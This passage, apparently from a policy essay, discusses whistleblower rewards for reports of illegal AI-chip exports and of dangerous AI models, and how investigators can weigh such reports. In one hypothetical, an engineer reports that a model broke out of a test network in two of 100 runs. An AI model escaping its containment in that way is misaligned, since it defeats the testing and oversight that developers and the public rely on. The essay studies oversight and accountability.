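The Department must decide within 60 days whether a report is credible and, if it is, open a formal investigation. It must also update the whistleblower at least every 90 days. Honest whistleblowers would learn fairly soon whether anyone was acting on their information. But investigators of False Claims Act suits often take about two years, and 60 days may be too short to assess a true but incomplete account of a shipment through three countries. Officials with a backlog could reject it for lack of detail, as the IRS does with many of the claims it receives.

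The Secretary could bar someone from making further reports after several that weren't credible. This would do more to stop people like the SEC's two prolific senders than the SEC's own rule does, which applies only to people who file frivolous claims for awards. But an anonymous sender could evade the ban, and a witness whose early reports were true but too vague could lose the chance to send better evidence later.

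The bill doesn't expressly disqualify someone who helped to smuggle the chips. The rule against information obtained through a crime might exclude some participants, but a court would have to decide how broadly it applies. Rewarding smugglers who report their partners could bring in excellent evidence. It could also tempt someone to arrange an illegal shipment through another company's warehouse and then report it, much as Macdaniel's gang reported a robbery it had induced two boys to commit. The shipment and the chips would be real, so checking the records wouldn't be enough to expose the scheme.

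### The argument over paying, and the chip bill's prospects

The bill's opening findings justify payment on the grounds that smuggled AI chips threaten national security and that rewards can bring in "high-value information". The evidence from the False Claims Act and SEC programs gives some support to the second claim, although neither program deals with exports.

The British regulators' worry that rewards tempt employees to bypass their companies would apply here too, since most whistleblowers wouldn't have to report internally first. Another objection is that a reward can't make an agency act. Lau and colleagues summarise a New York Times report that Commerce agents investigated Megaspeed for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, after which the case passed to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said Commerce had followed proper procedure. Whistleblowers couldn't take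 a case to court themselves, as they can under the False Claims Act, so an accurate tip could earn nothing if officials chose not to pursue a company.

The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act needs the House's approval as well as the Senate's. In November 2026 a scandal over the relationship between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a suspected Chinese intelligence asset increased interest in export controls. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) said Congress might restrict chip exports before the end of the year. On December 1 Lau and colleagues named four bills whose provisions legislators might add to the annual defence bill, but the Act wasn't among them. Like the AI bill, it will lapse if it doesn't become law before the new Congress begins.

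### Checking a shipment and checking a forecast

The two bills would send investigators very different kinds of evidence.

| | Report that chips went to China | Warning that a model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Records | Invoices, serial numbers, shipping papers, export licences | Test results, emails, safety plans |
| Test to apply | Did the rules allow this sale on that date? | Was the danger substantial, and was the response appropriate? |
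| Measure of scale | Number and type of chips | Estimate of future harm |
| What happens later | Investigators may find the chips | If nothing goes wrong, the warning may still have been right |

An invented report of smuggling has to match records that the liar doesn't control. If a dealer forged an invoice to make it look as if a rival had sold 500 chips to a banned buyer, investigators could ask the manufacturer who bought the chips with the serial numbers on the invoice, check it against customs papers and look for the chips. Nvidia has said that it will require some overseas cloud providers to verify where their chips are, which would create another record. False reports should therefore have a low chance of success, which, under the earlier model, makes a large reward safer here than in most fields.

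Exaggeration is also easier to detect, since investigators can count the chips, and the Secretary can reduce the award for inaccuracy.

Honest mistakes would still be common, because whether a shipment is illegal often depends on a document the witness hasn't seen. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By May 11, 2026, the Commerce Department had approved sales of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, but none had shipped. A packer who saw a crate of approved chips addressed to Shanghai might sincerely report it as a crime, and the Department could discover the mistake by looking up the licence it had issued.

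The rules also change. Until recently, a loophole let Chinese AI developers rent computing power on restricted chips in overseas data centres. On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department issued a rule to address it. A technician who reported such a rental as illegal in October might have been wrong about the law, even if every fact in the report was correct.

Some true reports of smuggling would remain unsubstantiated because the records are in another country or the buyer was a shell company that has since closed. But smuggling either happened or it didn't, whereas even full access to a company's files may not show whether a forecast is right.

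The engineer in the previous section estimated a 2 percent chance that a model would cause a catastrophic attack. If she had reported 10 percent instead and the company had released the model without incident, that outcome would be only weak evidence against her estimate, because a model with a 10 percent risk causes no disaster nine times out of ten, compared with 49 times out of 50 for a model with a 2 percent risk. Telling the two estimates apart would take many similar releases. After 30 of them, the chance of no disaster would be about 55 percent if the risk was 2 percent each time, and about 4 percent if it was 10. That test would be too dangerous to run, and no two models are alike enough for it to work properly.

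An exaggerated forecast is therefore much harder to expose than an exaggerated invoice. A mistaken forecast is also much harder to expose, because two competent researchers can look at the same results and disagree about the danger by a factor of ten. An employee can also be right and never receive official confirmation, especially if the company fixes the problem in response to the warning.

Each bill also covers some reports of the other kind. People could warn the Commerce Department that someone is about to export chips, which is a prediction, though investigators can usually check it within weeks. The AI bill covers stolen models, poor security and breaches of federal law, all of which leave evidence. If a security engineer reports that former contractors can still download a model's weights, an investigator with access to the system can test the claim in minutes.

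Even a warning about future harm usually contains facts about the past. The engineer could report that the model broke out of a test network in two runs out of 100, that her managers received the results on a Monday, and that they approved the release that Wednesday without adding safeguards. An investigator can confirm each of those statements without deciding whether the risk is 2 percent or 10 percent. The AI bill encourages such reports because it covers the company's response to the danger as well as how serious the danger was. Investigators would still have to judge whether the response was appropriate, but they could prove what the managers had decided.

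## Paying for reports of AI danger, and how far to trust them

The chip bill would pay a warehouse manager in Singapore for reporting smuggled servers, but neither bill in Congress would pay an engineer in San Francisco for reporting a dangerous model. Paying the engineer would be harder. Her company may not have broken any law, in which case there would be no fine to share with her. The harm she fears hasn't happened, and few officials could judge whether she is right. She may also own equity worth more than any likely award.

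### Too little money to share

The existing American programs pay whistleblowers a share of what the government collects. The government collects nothing when a danger is lawful, so a percentage reward would pay nothing for a warning about it. Legal protection can still cover such warnings, and LawAI, the website of the Institute for Law & AI, argues that it should.

Some AI laws set fines, but their size varies widely. SB 53 fines a large developer at most $1 million per violation, so even a 30 percent share would be at most $300,000. Under the EU's AI Act, a company with a worldwide turnover of €10 billion could owe up to €300 million. If the EU paid rewards, a 10 percent share of that fine would be €30 million.

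An award also has to compete with the equity that AI companies give their staff. AIWI reports that Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI equity, which made up 85 percent of his family's net worth. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the equity had vested, so he had already earned it. If someone in his position had a one-in-five chance of an award, like the engineer in the earlier model, the award would have to exceed $10 million to make up for the risk. That is about four times the SEC's average award in fiscal 2026. To pay that much, the government would need to collect more than $33 million if the award were a 30 percent share, or more than $100 million if it were 10 percent.

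Kokotajlo took the risk without expecting an award, so some people will speak out without one. For others, it may be cheaper to reduce what they would lose than to offer an award that exceeds it. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) cites self-reported figures that put an Anthropic engineer's median pay at about $557,000 a year, 44 to 57 percent of it in equity. Ganz and Koch want the law to state that workers can recover equity they lose through retaliation. That wouldn't cover a fall in the equity's value caused by the report itself. If an accurate report cut the company's value by a fifth, an employee with $2 million in equity would lose $400,000 without any retaliation, and nobody would owe her compensation.

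### Paying before any harm, and finding someone to check

If rewards were paid only after a disaster, an engineer who persuaded regulators to stop a dangerous release would get nothing. There might be no fine either. A program could instead pay for reports of things that have already happened, such as a skipped test or a hidden incident, if the law made them punishable. It would then attract reports of breaches, including minor ones, but would offer nothing to an engineer worried about a model that broke no law.

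In a report written in 2023, the research organisation Rethink Priorities proposed a different kind of payment, a "safety bounty", which an AI company pays to people who find flaws in its systems. The company can hold an open contest with a panel of judges, or invite testers it trusts to examine its internal systems. It can pay a bounty even if no law was broken and no fine was imposed, and the tester can demonstrate the flaw. But a company that already knows about a flaw and wants to hide it is unlikely to pay someone for exposing it.

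Some reports about AI take little expertise to check. *Stopping AI Harm Starts with Protecting Whistleblowers* (Cortese, Hong and Lin, 2025) describes a Microsoft engineer who told the Federal Trade Commission and Microsoft's board in 2024 that the company's image generator, Copilot Designer, was producing graphic and violent content. An official could test that claim by typing requests into the product. A claim about an unreleased model is much harder to test, so Ganz and Koch recommend that every agency that receives AI reports have technical experts on hand. Without them, an agency might pay for convincing false reports and reject true ones that it didn't understand.

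### Rewards that AI workers can already seek

An employee of an AI company can earn a reward today for reporting a danger if the company lied about it to investors or the government. Suppose a company tells investors that outside testers found no serious risk in its model, when the testers had warned that it could help someone make a biological weapon. An employee could report the lie to the SEC. If the SEC collected $50 million, the employee could receive between $5 million and $15 million. If the company had told investors about the warning and released the model anyway, the danger would be the same, but the employee would get no reward from the SEC.

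The SEC has seldom brought AI-related fraud cases. Debevoise & Plimpton wrote in March 2026 that the agency had charged only one under its chairman, Paul Atkins, although it had made AI a priority for examinations and enforcement. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act may also protect employees of listed companies when their reports about AI involve securities or shareholder fraud, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*.

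A lie to a federal customer could lead to a suit under the False Claims Act. If a company sold the government a $10 million AI system and falsely certified that it had passed a required safety test, triple damages could reach $30 million. The whistleblower who brought the suit would then receive between $4.5 million and $9 million. The damages would be lower if the court found the system was still worth something to the government.

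Both routes give a frightened researcher a reason to present a safety concern as fraud. Investigators can test the fraud claim by comparing what the company said with what its staff had told it, but showing that the company lied wouldn't prove that the model was as dangerous as the researcher thought.

In 2024, whistleblowers complained to the SEC about the agreements that OpenAI used with its employees. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *The Urgent Case for the AI Whistleblower Protections* lists their main allegations:

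- The agreements banned employees from disparaging the company and made no exception for reports of securities violations to the SEC.
- Employees needed the company's consent before they disclosed confidential information to federal authorities.
- Employees had to keep the agreements confidential, even where the terms themselves violated securities law.
- Employees had to give up whistleblower awards.

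OpenAI claims to have addressed the problem. The law firm Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto represents whistleblowers, so it has an interest in stronger laws, but the SEC could check these allegations by reading the contracts. The allegations concerned employees' freedom to report, not the safety of OpenAI's models. The alleged waiver matters when designing a reward because the money won't persuade an employee to report if she believes she has signed away her right to it.

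### Proposals for AI rewards

*Certified Safe* (2024), a plan for government approval of the most advanced AI models, calls for federal protections and rewards for AI companies' staff to make the rules easier to enforce. A National Law Review article similarly argues that the law should ensure complaints are "welcomed and rewarded".

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) proposes a dedicated office to receive and investigate reports about AI. It would pay whistleblowers a share of the sanction, perhaps more than the SEC's 10 to 30 percent, because AI workers may be giving up high-paying careers. The reward would always have to be smaller than the sanction. If a $10 million fine earned a $12 million reward, a company and an employee could arrange a breach together, pay the fine and split the remaining $2 million. Beri and Baker also suggest that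 auditors might not need the full reward, and that the program should perhaps grow slowly, because AI companies could use a very generous one as an excuse to resist audits.

Beri and Baker based their advice on 30 whistleblowers chosen at random from lists of notable cases between 1978 and 2020. At least 87 percent appeared to have a moral motive and 27 percent a financial one, while at least a third seemed to hold a grudge. These figures suggest that people with mixed motives can expose real wrongdoing. But Beri and Baker acknowledge that all 30 reported successfully, so their data can't show whether people who want money are wrong more often. The sample is also a poor test of what rewards do, because only four of the 30 used a legal process that could have paid them.

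Beri and Baker answer the objection that rewards attract false reports by arguing that the number of false reports matters less than how often they succeed. The earlier models support this argument, as long as the office can tell true reports from false ones. Beri and Baker also use Givati's model to argue for large rewards in AI, where whistleblowers have a lot to lose, but in that model the best reward is zero once false reports succeed often enough. Their case for large rewards is therefore strongest for breaches that leave records and weak for forecasts the office can't test.

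Another objection is that money may displace a sense of duty. Beri and Baker cite a review by the economist Niklas Wallmeier that suggests the experimental evidence is conflicting, and they judge that the benefits of rewards outweigh this risk. Ganz and Koch recommend double back pay, and fines for retaliation that go to the worker, but their recommendations don't include payment for information.

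### Whistleblowers in proposed AI agreements

Some researchers want governments to agree on red lines for AI, meaning limits that no developer may cross. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose banning training runs that use more than 10^24 computing operations, a hundredth of SB 53's threshold. They would also ban anyone from keeping more computing power outside monitored facilities than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide. Governments would look for hidden chips through supply records, power use, inspections, intelligence and whistleblowers. If a whistleblower reports 50 chips in a warehouse, an inspector can go and count them. The agreement would also restrict some research, and a report of a forbidden experiment could be much harder to confirm.

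*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines six ways to check compliance: whistleblowers, security features in chips, devices that monitor data traffic, sensors that measure things such as power use, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Whistleblower programs need no new technology, but a government determined to cheat could confine the work to a few loyal people. That would be difficult at present, since OpenAI credited 287 contributors for GPT-4 and Google DeepMind credited 1,254 for Gemini. If AI systems take over more of the work, fewer people will be able to report a breach.

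Whistleblowers would need protection from a state as well as an employer. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes asylum for whistleblowers and reporting channels that withstand intense state surveillance, and rates both as highly feasible within a year. Baker and colleagues suggest that relevant employees regularly visit a building that the inspectors control. If every visit were the same length, the government couldn't tell who had reported something.

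These visits would also help inspectors check what a company had told them. An employee could use a supervised computer to read the company's declarations about her own work and say whether they were true. She couldn't take away models, data or code, which would protect trade secrets but leave inspectors with less evidence to examine afterwards.

Baker and colleagues list financial rewards as a possible incentive but recognise that money could prompt fake allegations. They suggest paying only when inspectors can independently confirm the report. (Mauricio Baker also co-wrote the proposal for an AI whistleblower office, so the two papers aren't independent support for rewards.) Asylum could also tempt people to make false reports. It might be worth more than cash to someone who wants to leave an authoritarian country, and a government may have to grant it before anyone has checked the accusation.

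### What one report is worth

Suppose an international body has to decide whether a developer has crossed a red line, and it has one insider's report. How much it should trust the report depends on how often insiders report real breaches, how often they raise false alarms, and how likely a breach was before the report. Nobody has measured these rates for AI, so the numbers below are invented for illustration.

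In a hypothetical group of 2,000 developers, 100 (5 percent) have committed a breach and 1,900 haven't. Without a reward, insiders report 30 percent of the breaches and raise a false alarm in 2 percent of the other cases. A reward raises those rates to 50 and 5 percent. A false alarm can be a fabrication, an exaggeration or an honest mistake.

| | Without a reward | With a reward |
|---|---|---|
| Breaches that insiders report | 30 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
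| False alarms | 38 of 1,900 | 95 of 1,900 |
| Chance of a breach after one report | 30 of 68, or 44% | 50 of 145, or 34% |
| Chance of a breach if nobody reports | 3.6% | 2.7% |

The reward reveals 20 more breaches, but it makes each report weaker evidence of a breach. It also makes the absence of a report slightly more reassuring, because insiders report more of the real breaches.

A reward doesn't have to weaken a report as evidence. If the reward increased the false-alarm rate only to 3 percent, one report would raise the estimated chance of a breach to 47 percent, higher than a report would raise it without the reward.

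The starting estimate matters more than the reward in this example. If 1 percent of developers crossed the line, one unpaid report would raise the chance to 13 percent. If 20 percent did, the same report would raise it to 79 percent. Two honest officials who started with different views of the company could therefore read the same report and reach opposite conclusions.

### Evidence that restores the weight

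At either 34 or 44 percent, the body has good reason to investigate but too little evidence to punish anyone. Baker and colleagues list steps that inspectors could take when the evidence is ambiguous, such as asking the developer for an explanation, investigating the suspect site more closely, or demanding more intrusive access. In an extreme case, inspectors could have the developer switch off its computers during the investigation.

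Records can more than restore the credibility that a report loses because of the reward. Suppose the data centre's power logs would show an unexplained surge in 80 percent of real breaches and in 10 percent of other cases. If the body starts with a 34 percent chance of a breach and finds a surge, the chance rises to 81 percent. If it finds none, the chance falls to about 10 percent. The logs should come from the power company or from a system that the whistleblower can't alter. They also have to provide evidence that the report wasn't already based on. If the whistleblower reported a breach because he had seen the surge, finding the same surge confirms that he read the log correctly but not that he understood its cause.

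A second insider helps even more in this example. If two independent insiders both reported through a program that pays, the chance would rise from 34 to 84 percent. If one had only heard the story from the other, it would stay at 34 percent. Two engineers who have read the same misleading email may make the same mistake, and two people who plan to share a reward may invent the same story, as Macdaniel's gang did. The body should ask each insider separately how they know.

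Baker and colleagues also suggest partial penalties for ambiguous findings, to deter a developer from hiding a serious violation behind several doubtful ones. Combining these penalties with whistleblower rewards would be risky. If a whistleblower received a share of a penalty imposed on suspicion, a liar could be paid without anyone confirming the accusation.

### How a reporter's money should count

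The body should know whether anyone has paid the whistleblower or promised to, and what the payment depends on. A whistleblower has a much stronger reason to lie if a rival company pays for the accusation itself, or if a bet pays off as soon as the share price falls, than if a reward depends on independent confirmation. An anonymous whistleblower could disclose such interests through a lawyer.

A whistleblower's financial interest should affect how much the body relies on their word. It should have little effect on facts that the body has confirmed elsewhere, since an authentic power log shows the same surge whoever pointed it out. The body should not reduce the 34 percent figure merely because this whistleblower hopes to be paid, since the figure already allows for the extra false alarms that the reward attracts. A particular fact about the person, such as a secret payment from a competitor,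 would justify a further reduction.

A whistleblower should not lose legal protection because she has a financial interest in reporting. Ganz and Koch, in line with the EU Directive, would grant protection regardless of motive. A court decides whether a company may dismiss her, which is a separate question from whether the body assessing her report should believe her.

A financial stake can also make a whistleblower more credible. An employee who holds equity in the company could lose money if the accusation is believed, and Kokotajlo put most of his family's wealth at risk. That is strong evidence that he was sincere, but a sincere person can still be mistaken about what a future model will do. Executives who deny an accusation usually hold equity too, so the body should ask for their records as readily as it asks for the whistleblower's.
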